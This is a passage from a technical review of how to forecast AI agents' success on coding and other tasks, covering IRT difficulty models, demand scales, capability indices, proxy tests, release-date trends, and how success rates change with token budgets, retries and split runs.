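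All the agents in *CWE-bench* tried the same tasks equally often, so their estimated abilities rank them in the same order as their average scores. The fit adds estimates of task difficulty, which, as in BRIDGE, are unreliable for tasks that no agent solved.

The Rasch model also makes the strong assumption that one number describes an agent. If agent A has a higher ability than agent B, the model predicts that A is more likely to succeed on every task, whether the task involves databases or web design. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies the same formula to language models' answers to planning problems and reports evidence for two distinct abilities within planning alone.

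A more basic problem for forecasting is that ordinary IRT treats each task as a label in a table, so it has no difficulty estimate for a task that isn't in the table.

### Model ability plus scaffold ability minus difficulty

Ge and colleagues changed the formula in two ways to forecast results that aren't in the table. They split the agent's ability into one number for the language model and one for the scaffold:

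p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b))

If the model has an ability of 1.2, the scaffold adds 0.4 and the task has a difficulty of 2.0, the total after subtracting difficulty is −0.4 and the chance of success is 40%. With a scaffold that adds 1.0 instead of 0.4, the chance rises to 55%.

Splitting an agent's ability into a model component and a scaffold component lets researchers combine public leaderboards, because two leaderboards often share a model or a scaffold but rarely share an agent. It also lets them forecast how an untested pairing of model and scaffold will perform, as long as each has appeared separately.

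An agent's success rate can depend heavily on its scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), and 62% with the best public scaffold for that model.

It is less clear that adding the two abilities is the right way to combine them. In a test on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues got an AUC of 0.939 from the sum and 0.937 from the larger ability alone. The test barely distinguishes these rules, although they imply different effects of a better scaffold on a strong model. Ge and colleagues also warn that addition may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

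The other change is to predict the difficulty from features of the task. They first fit ordinary IRT to the tasks with known results. Then they fit a linear formula that turns a task's features into its difficulty, with a penalty on large weights so that it doesn't latch onto coincidences. They get the features in two ways:

- **Embeddings.** An open-weight language model reads the task, its reference solution and a question about how difficult the task is for a coding agent. The features are the long list of numbers inside the network after the last token. The best of the 17 models they tried was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.
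- **Graded features.** Claude Opus 4.6 grades the task on a fixed rubric. For example, an error description gets 1 if it is vague and 5 if it includes an exact error message or stack trace. Other grades cover the specialist knowledge required, the likely complexity of the debugging, and how unusual the task is. GPT-5.4 explores the code in a session of up to 100 messages and supplies three more grades, such as how widely the fix is likely to spread.

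Forecasting with the full set of graded features therefore involves its own short agent run, which could use more compute than trying an easy task.

Here is how the grades turn into a forecast, with invented weights:

difficulty = 0.5 × knowledge + 0.7 × debugging − 0.4 × error specificity

Suppose the report of the empty-password bug scores 2 for knowledge, 2 for debugging and 4 for specificity. Its difficulty is then 0.8, and an agent with a total ability of 1.6 has a 69% chance of solving it. If the owner had written only "login is broken" and the specificity score had dropped to 1, the difficulty would be 2.0 and the chance 40%.

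### Forecasts for new tasks

Ge and colleagues tested the method on four coding benchmarks. Besides the two SWE-bench versions and Terminal-Bench, they used GSO, in which an agent has to speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed an expert achieved. They hid a fifth of the tasks at a time and forecast the results on them. These are the AUCs:

| Benchmark | Baseline | Statement only, graded features | Statement only, embeddings | With solution, tests and code | Oracle |
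|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.755 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.695 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The baseline is each agent's average success rate, which only separates strong agents from weak ones. The oracle is ordinary IRT fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones, so it isn't a forecast. It shows roughly how well the method could do if it knew each task's difficulty. The gap between the last two columns is large on every benchmark, so most of the remaining error comes from estimating difficulty.

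People are likely to quote the figures in the fifth column, but nobody could achieve them on a real job. They depend on the reference solution, which is the code change that fixed the bug, and an owner who already had that wouldn't need an agent. The solution affects more than the grade for its own complexity, because Claude also sees it while grading everything else, including how hard the debugging looks.

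The statement-only columns are a fairer guide. To produce them, Ge and colleagues removed the solution and tests from the grading prompt and graded the tasks again. On SWE-bench Verified, the statement-only AUC of 0.786 closes 30% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle, compared with 54% for the full set of features. On GSO, the statement-only forecasts are no better than the baseline, which isn't very surprising because a GSO task statement contains little beyond the name of the function to speed up. The prompt for Terminal-Bench included the benchmark's own label of "easy", "medium" or "hard", which somewhat raised the figure for graded features.

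Someone with a real task usually has the code as well as the statement. Adding the grades from exploring the code raises the AUC to 0.797 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.735 on SWE-bench Pro, and hardly changes it on the other two benchmarks. Adding the tests raises it to 0.833 on SWE-bench Verified. The owner of the login bug could get some of that benefit by writing the two small password tests in advance, but probably not all. The SWE-bench tests come from the developers who fixed each bug, so the tests can reveal details of the fix that an owner wouldn't know yet.

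The AUC for a single agent will probably be lower than any of these, because there are no stronger and weaker agents to tell apart.

### New pairings and new benchmarks

The method does much better when the task is familiar and the agent is new. It does much worse when a whole benchmark is new:

| What is new | Benchmark | Baseline | Forecast | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model–scaffold pairing | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
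| Model–scaffold pairing | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

For new pairings, the baseline is the share of other agents that solved each task, and the forecast comes close to the oracle. That accuracy depends on a record of other agents attempting the same task. The forecast is useful for choosing a scaffold for a model or deciding where an adaptive test should start, but someone with a new bug has no such record.

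To test the method on new benchmarks, Ge and colleagues fitted it to three benchmarks and forecast results on the fourth. The baseline is the model's average success rate on the other benchmarks, and the forecasts in the table use graded features. Adding embeddings made the forecasts worse, with scores of 0.674 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.719 on GSO. On familiar benchmarks, adding them usually helped a little, so the embeddings probably pick up quirks of particular benchmarks that don't carry over to new ones.

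An unfamiliar codebase with its own conventions is arguably closer to a new benchmark than to a new task from an old one, so an AUC of about 0.7 is the more realistic expectation. Even that figure was obtained partly with grades from a model that saw the reference solution. Ge and colleagues describe these predicted difficulties as a coarse first estimate.

### No budget and no check on calibration

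The formula does not include a budget. An agent with a total ability of 1.6 gets the same 40% forecast on a task of difficulty 2.0 whether it may use 100,000 tokens or 10 million. The abilities depend on whatever limits applied when the leaderboard entries ran, so a high ability may reflect a generous limit rather than a capable agent. To forecast success within 2 million tokens, a forecaster would need results from runs with about that limit, or would have to treat each combination of agent and budget as a separate agent.

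The outcome being predicted can also differ from the one the forecaster cares about. Terminal-Bench agents get several attempts per task, and Ge and colleagues count a task as solved if at least half succeed. A task with a 60% success rate per attempt would usually count as solved, which is misleading for someone who will run the agent once. When Ge and colleagues scored each attempt separately instead, the AUC of the forecasts hardly changed.

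The results are also all AUCs, which don't measure calibration. If every task in a new benchmark is one unit harder than predicted, a predicted 40% chance of success should be 20%, but the AUC stays the same. This error is likely in practice, because someone starting on a new kind of work has no results for placing its tasks on the old difficulty scale.

As with uncertain human times, the forecaster should average the probability of success over the task's possible difficulties. A task that seems two units easier than the agent's ability gets a forecast of 88%, but if its true difficulty is equally likely to be two units above or below the estimate, the right forecast is 74%. When difficulty estimates are this rough, the forecaster should pull probabilities towards 50% and, if possible, check them against finished jobs.

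### Demand scales

An IRT difficulty doesn't explain what makes a task hard, and it depends on which agents and tasks were in the table. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with 18 scales that have fixed definitions. Each scale measures how much a task demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, from 0 for no demand to "5 or above". Two of the scales measure how unusual the task is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because ten simple additions need no more mathematical skill than one but give an agent more chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to guess than open ones.

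GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people graded a sample of the questions, then settled on consensus grades. Agreement between these grades and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Abilities and demands can therefore be compared directly. The 2026 version in *Nature* gives the example of a small reasoning model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, are both meant to test mathematical reasoning, but their demands differ. A typical GSM8K problem demands 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model answers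 90.5% of them correctly. The hard part of OlymMATH has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scores 13.3% on it.

To get a probability for each question, Zhou and colleagues train a random forest on the 19 numbers, separately for each of 15 language models. They compare it with two forecasters that work from the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, and the other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The results are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

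| Test questions | AUC, demand scales | AUC, fine-tuned Llama | AUC, word embeddings | Calibration error (ECE), demand scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model predicts success just as well as the random forest that uses the demand scales. However, training the fine-tuned model to predict a single AI model's success took 300 hours on a GPU, while training the random forest took four seconds. The demand scales predict better on unfamiliar tasks. On new benchmarks, the word embeddings rank questions slightly worse than guessing.

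Zhou and colleagues' AUC of 0.75 is in one way more impressive than the 0.70 or so that Ge and colleagues got on new benchmarks. It is computed for one model at a time, so none of it comes from telling strong models from weak ones. Some of it does come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones (GPT-4o gets 99% on one of the 20 benchmarks and 27% on another), which wouldn't help someone sort a list of similar bugs. The calibration error stays small even on new benchmarks, which is rarer and arguably more useful, though it rises to 0.12 for the fine-tuned model.

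Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers named after the set of graded questions, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. For comparison, predicting success every time would have been 71% accurate for GPT-4o, which answered 71% of the questions correctly.

A bigger limitation is that the method was tested on language models answering text questions, not on agents using tools over many steps. The rubrics omit skills such as navigation and recovering from a failed command. The method also predicts less well on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, the AUC drops from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% correctly.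 Current models are far stronger than o1, so the scales would need much harder questions to separate likely successes from likely failures.

The approach still looks promising for agents, and the rubric from Ge and colleagues is similar, including a grade for how unusual the task is. The main difference is that they combine all the grades into one difficulty score. A random forest can learn that a model can't solve a task because it lacks one skill the task needs, even when the task's overall demands are modest, whereas a single sum would hide this.

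### Capability indices for an untested agent

All these methods need results from the agent or, for the formula with separate abilities, from its model and its scaffold. A new model may have no results, so the forecaster has to estimate its ability some other way. The forecast is quite sensitive to this estimate. In the example with a 40% chance of success, an error of half a unit in ability changes the forecast to 29% or 52%, depending on the direction of the error.

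A new model usually arrives with a handful of published benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine such scores into one capability number, even for models that took different tests. The formula is IRT again, applied to average scores instead of single tasks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A model's score on a benchmark can be estimated as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is large if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. This formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and an α of 3, GPT-5 would score 68% and GPT-4o 13%. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind most of this work, publishes updated capability estimates as the Epoch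 Capabilities Index.

The formula explains 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures measure how well the formula fits known scores, because the same scores were used to determine the capabilities. Forecasts of unseen scores would be less accurate.

The formula is less reliable for coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code. They also cite their colleague Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found that a second number explains much of the variation that the index misses. He called this number "Claudiness", and a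 high value means that a model is good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics. A forecaster with a coding task should therefore give coding benchmarks extra weight, or correct the index by how far the developer's earlier models scored above or below their predictions.

The index gives a benchmark average, so it still has to connect to a single task. One route is through the time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85. In minutes, it is

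horizon = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons worse than guessing their average would have. The line is steep, so an error of 0.1 in the capability, less than the gap between GPT-5 and o3, changes the horizon by about 45%. The forecaster could also skip the horizon and fit a line from the index to IRT abilities, using models that have both, but neither method accounts for the scaffold.

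### Cheap proxy tests

If nobody has published scores for the agent, the forecaster can run a short test. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for short tests that could stand in for much longer ones (*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, NeurIPS 2025 workshop). They guessed that long tasks depend on basic traits such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and wrote programs that generate simple tests of each. Scores on one adaptability test, modelled on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the tests takes about ten steps, compared with hundreds for many of the evaluations it correlates with.

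It is easy to read too much into a correlation that high. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests correlate across a mixed group of old and new models. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With eight models, for instance, an observed correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.74 to 0.99. The best of several proxies will also look better than it is, because its ranking is partly due to luck. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

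A proxy test would be more convincing if it could separate models of the same generation, since most users are choosing between such models. One practical advantage over the index is that forecasters can run the test with the scaffold and token limit they intend to use.

### Forecasts from release dates

For a model that doesn't exist yet, the only input may be its expected release date. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to forecast how well the best agents would do at the start of 2026.

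The forecasts work in two steps. A straight line first converts the date into the Elo rating that the best model of that date should have on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score.

To choose this method, they tested six alternatives on 38 older models and six question-answering benchmarks, always fitting to earlier models and forecasting later ones. Predicting the rating from the date and then the score from the rating had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. Replacing the rating with a summary of benchmark results did slightly better, at 8.2, but fewer of the leading models had the necessary data. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence for the accuracy of a forecast of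 almost a year.

For agents, they ran 17 models with a simple scaffold, capped at 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and made a second forecast that included the best public results with any scaffold. For January 2026 they predicted:

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | no forecast |

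On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the best score from a major developer by the end of that year. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, which is within the typical error of the earlier tests. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their data came mostly from before the rise of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn in September 2024, just before that rise, would have slightly underestimated the following year's results.

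The forecasts of when agents would reach a given level were much less precise. The 95% interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027, and the one for matching human experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

These forecasts are for the best model available at a given time. Developers often release a small, cheap model alongside a large one, so models with the same release date can differ in ability. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all their models, not only the leading ones, predictions from release date had a typical error of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for predictions from Elo rating. Once a model has a rating or a few benchmark scores, its release date is the worst of these predictors.

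## How the chance of success changes with tokens, money and time

Forecasts based only on ability and difficulty ignore the budget. To include it, a forecaster needs the success curve F(B), the chance of success within a budget of B. A bigger budget allows one longer run or several separate runs, and these can affect the chance of success very differently.

### Performance profiles

Computer scientists studied such curves long before language models existed. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) considered a robot that has to recognise objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies. They proposed *anytime algorithms*, which can be stopped at any point and return a better answer the longer they have run. A *performance profile* plots the value of the answer against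 computing time.

One of their profiles rises quickly and then flattens. Another, "one-shot improvement", stays at zero until some moment, then jumps to its full value. A task with a pass/fail grader has this second shape, because a partial fix for the login bug scores zero. The jump comes at the time-to-success T, and averaging the jumps of many runs gives the smooth success curve. A gradual rise in the curve therefore doesn't mean that the work in any one run improves gradually.

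Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out when to stop if delay has a cost. If an answer's value after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt) and each second costs c, the best stopping time is

t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.2 seconds. Doubling the cost of delay cuts it to 2.2 seconds. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of controlling a system that combines several anytime algorithms.

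The stopping rule changes if someone checks the agent's work as it goes, because spending then ends with the first success. The rule should then depend on the chance of success in the next stretch, given that the agent hasn't succeeded yet. In the earlier example of ten runs, three succeeded within 2 million tokens, three more within 10 million, and four never did. A run that has used 2 million tokens without success therefore has a 3/7 chance of succeeding in the next 8 million. If a fix is worth $30, that chance is worth about $12.90. At $3 per million tokens, the next 8 million would cost $24 for each of the four runs that fail. That averages about $13.70 across all seven runs, before counting the tokens the successful runs use. Continuing to 10 million tokens would therefore cost more than it is worth, even though the chance of success would keep rising.

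### Several separate attempts

Suppose one attempt at the login bug uses 400,000 tokens and 25 minutes, and succeeds 30% of the time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The owner has 2 million tokens and one hour. Running the attempts one after another leaves time for only two, which gives a 51% chance of success. The tokens are enough for five attempts, and running all five in parallel raises the chance to 83% and takes 25 minutes. A better plan is to start three at once and run two more only if all three fail. This keeps the chance at 83%, fits within the hour, and reduces average use from 2 million tokens to about 1.5 million.

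With no limit on attempts, the average number needed is 1/p. If each costs c, then

expected cost of a success = c / p

At $3 per million tokens, an attempt costs $1.20 and a success costs $4 on average. Limiting the number of sequential attempts doesn't change the average cost per success, because it lowers average spending and the chance of success in the same proportion. Running five attempts in parallel raises the average cost per success to $7.20, since the owner pays for all five even when the first is correct.

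The cost per attempt should include checking. If the owner spends ten minutes reviewing each fix, and that time is worth $10, each attempt costs $11.20 instead of $1.20. At a 30% success rate, that is about $37 per success. An agent that costs $5 in tokens per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time would be cheaper, at $25 per success.

### Easy tasks and hopeless ones

The 83% figure holds only if 30% is the agent's chance on this particular bug, not its average over easy and hopeless ones. Statisticians often describe how success rates vary between tasks with a *beta distribution*, which has two parameters. If the rates follow Beta(0.3, 0.7), they average 30%, but 43% of tasks have a success rate below 10% and about 8% have one above 90%.

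The chance that five attempts all fail is now

(0.7/1) × (1.7/2) × (2.7/3) × (3.7/4) × (4.7/5) = 0.47

so five attempts succeed 53% of the time instead of 83%. Each factor is larger than the one before, because every failure is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones. The next attempt's chance of success is 15% after one failure, 10% after two and 5% after five. If an attempt costs $1.20 and a fix is worth $30, another try is worthwhile while its chance is above 4%, so the owner should give up after seven failures. If every bug had a 30% chance, it would never make sense to give up.

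The formula c / p correctly gives $4 per success if the agent tries each of many bugs once. But if the agent keeps retrying one particular bug until that bug is fixed, the expected cost is infinite under this distribution, because too many bugs have a success rate close to zero.

A forecaster can measure how much success rates vary between tasks by running each task at least twice. If every task had a 30% success rate, both runs would succeed on 9% of tasks. If success rates followed a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution, whose average is still 30%, both runs would succeed on 19.5%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses this kind of statistic and warns that runs launched together may fail together, for example because they share infrastructure. Shared failures make tasks look more varied than they are, so comparing runs from different batches is better.

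Zhao also uses repeated runs to test whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task, as some researchers have concluded from analyses of time horizons. For five frontier models in METR's original data, the runs were evidence against a constant or falling average failure rate. This result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in METR's later data it also depends on how the human times were obtained.

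### Extrapolating from a few attempts

*Coverage* is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. It is tempting to measure coverage for a few attempts and extend the curve, but very different sets of tasks can have similar curves at the start:

| Success rates of the tasks | 1 attempt | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every task | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
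| Beta(0.3, 0.7) | 30% | 41% | 53% | 62% | 81% |
| 40% of tasks impossible, the rest spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 55% | 59% |

The last two rows differ by only three percentage points after five attempts. With 100 test tasks, random error in coverage is about five points, so that difference would probably be undetectable. After 100 attempts, the rows differ by 22 points.

A common formula for extrapolation is coverage = exp(−a k^(−b)), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted to the data. It approaches 100% as k grows, so using it means assuming that no task is impossible. Fitted to the last row's results for one and five attempts, it predicts 78% coverage after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 59%.

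Under Beta(0.3, 0.7), halving the share of unsolved tasks takes about ten times as many attempts. Coverage therefore looks fairly straight when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, but the line must eventually flatten because coverage can't exceed 100%. Extrapolating to twice as many attempts is usually reasonable, but coverage at a hundred times as many depends mostly on the share of nearly impossible tasks, which is hard to estimate from a few attempts.

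### Recognising a correct solution

Retries help only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. If the owner has five proposed fixes and chooses one at random, the chance of getting a good one is still 30%.

A test that sometimes accepts bad fixes is a partial solution. Suppose it accepts every correct fix and 5% of wrong ones, and the owner keeps trying until it accepts something. The accepted fix is correct with probability

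p / (p + 0.05(1 − p))

If a test accepts every correct solution and 5% of incorrect ones, a solution that passes has a 90% chance of being correct on a task with a 30% success rate, but only a 17% chance on a task with a 1% success rate. Retrying a very hard task until a solution passes therefore mostly finds incorrect solutions that the test accepts.

The same problem arises within a single run when the agent can submit several answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, solve rates dropped most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Solve rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models tended to keep a correct fix once they had it. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

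### Measured curves on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues (June 2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models on five benchmarks. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They also included earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

In the main experiment, each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. All runs used the same simple scaffold, which replaced earlier turns with a summary when the history passed 130,000 tokens so the run could continue. A run also ended if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

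The table compares each benchmark's largest typical budget with the cap in the study. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in score (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
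| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. For TerminalBench, they found little improvement mostly because they raised the budget by only 37%. All six models' success rates were still rising at the cap. If they kept rising by roughly nine points per tenfold increase in budget, a budget of 100 million tokens could raise them a lot. This rate is a rough estimate because it comes from a small gain that varied between models.

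HealthBench has the clearest plateau, as every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones mostly kept improving, but there were only 12 problems, so a single problem can noticeably change the average.

The cybersecurity tests had the largest token caps. One has 71 puzzles in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, with a cap of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at that limit. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and has a cap of 100 million tokens. Three of five models were still improving at that cap. The oldest had levelled off at a low score and the newest at a high one, so a flat curve alone doesn't show whether an agent is weak or has nearly finished.

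Raising the token cap can only help runs that would otherwise run out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 69% of runs succeeded, 31% ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens, so a higher cap would have helped almost none of the failures. On TerminalBench with feedback, 13% of runs ran out of tokens, and some of those could have succeeded with a higher cap.

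Telling the model that an answer was wrong helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing more than one answer raised success by 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no clear effect on eventual success. A forecaster should therefore not apply a curve measured with feedback to an agent that will work without it.

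Newer models generally solved more tasks, and more reliably, when given large budgets. On cyber tasks, AISI and the company Irregular found that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. An older model's success curve may therefore level off too early to predict a newer model's accurately.

### One long run or several shorter ones

If F(B) is the success curve for one task, dividing a budget of B among k independent runs gives

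1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k

For the ten runs described earlier, F is 0.3 at 2 million tokens and 0.6 at 10 million. The chance that at least one of five 2-million-token runs succeeds is 83%, compared with 60% for one 10-million-token run. But if F(2 million) were only 0.05, because the agent needs most of that budget just to understand the code, the chance for the five short runs would be 23%, and the long run would be much better.

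One long run and several separate runs with the same total number of tokens are equally good if an unfinished run has the same chance of success with each additional token. Separate runs are better if that chance falls as the run continues, for example because the agent is stuck on a bad idea. One long run is better if the chance rises as the agent learns about the task.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full cap with ten runs that each got a tenth of it:

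| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

Dividing the last column by ten gives roughly the number of tokens each run needs before splitting the budget makes sense. On SWE-Bench Pro this is 2.3 to 3 million tokens, more than the entire budget for the login bug. The comparison counts a task as solved if any run solves it, so it also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer.

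HealthBench illustrates the effect of varied difficulty. Its curves level off by 16,000 tokens, so a run with a tenth of the cap is practically as good as one with all of it. If every task had a 50% success rate, ten runs would solve 99.9% of them, but they solved only 78%. (The 50% rate for one run is almost automatic, because the researchers counted a score above the median as a success.)

The advantage of splitting was usually smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

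In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks without a pass mark, such as making a program faster. They compared the scores of agents' best solutions so far and converted the results into Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means winning with odds of 10 to 1. If one agent makes n independent attempts and another makes m of equal quality, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first agent wins with odds of n to m. The benchmark for separate attempts is therefore a gain of exactly 400 points for ten times as many attempts, whatever the task.

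Four agents worked on 14 problems, with five sessions per problem and up to 100 million tokens per session. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, so continuing a session was better than starting a new one. At the largest budgets, all four gained fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase in the pooled results.

The point where the gain falls to 400 suggests how long each session should be. Following this rule on a shape-packing puzzle meant dividing 100 million tokens into three sessions. The result was 264 points better than one long session and 355 points better than ten short ones. Those differences correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The best length varies by agent and task, so finding it takes trial runs on similar problems.

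### Comparing agents with people

People also do better with more time, and they can keep improving after agents level off. Liu, Mang and colleagues compared coding agents with past contestants in AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions where entrants keep improving a solution to raise its score. In one contest, the progress of two agents flattened during runs of up to 72 hours. The contestants kept improving for days, and the ten best overtook both agents. These were exceptional programmers, so an ordinary employee might never catch up with the agents.

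For a buyer, money is often a better scale than time. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget above which a person achieves more than an agent for the same spending. Suppose an agent makes a program 4% faster for $1,000 and then gets stuck, while a programmer gains 1% for every $500. The programmer catches up at $2,000 and is the better choice for larger budgets, though the agent may be better for smaller ones. The comparison should include the cost of the computers used for experiments as well as tokens and wages.

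Human time can also help predict how many tokens a task needs. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens required rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, similarly found that for most models, tokens per correct answer rose less than proportionally with human time.

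Both relationships probably understate the cost of long tasks. They include only tasks that agents solved, or solved fairly reliably, which tends to exclude tasks that would have needed far more tokens. AISI's figures also use the cheapest successful run, which costs less than a typical user should expect to pay.

AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These amounts are hard to reconcile with the fitted relationship. Even with a power of 1.0, a week-long task of 40 hours would need only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so billions of tokens for the week would imply at least 25 million for the hour. The rule is too loose for the owner to judge whether 2 million tokens are enough.

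Time horizons also depend on the budget. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Agents probably fail many long tasks for reasons other than a lack of tokens, because the horizon rose only sevenfold. Under the fitted relationship, it would have risen at least twentyfold, like the budget, if tokens were the only obstacle. AISI lists predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open problem.

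### Converting time into tokens

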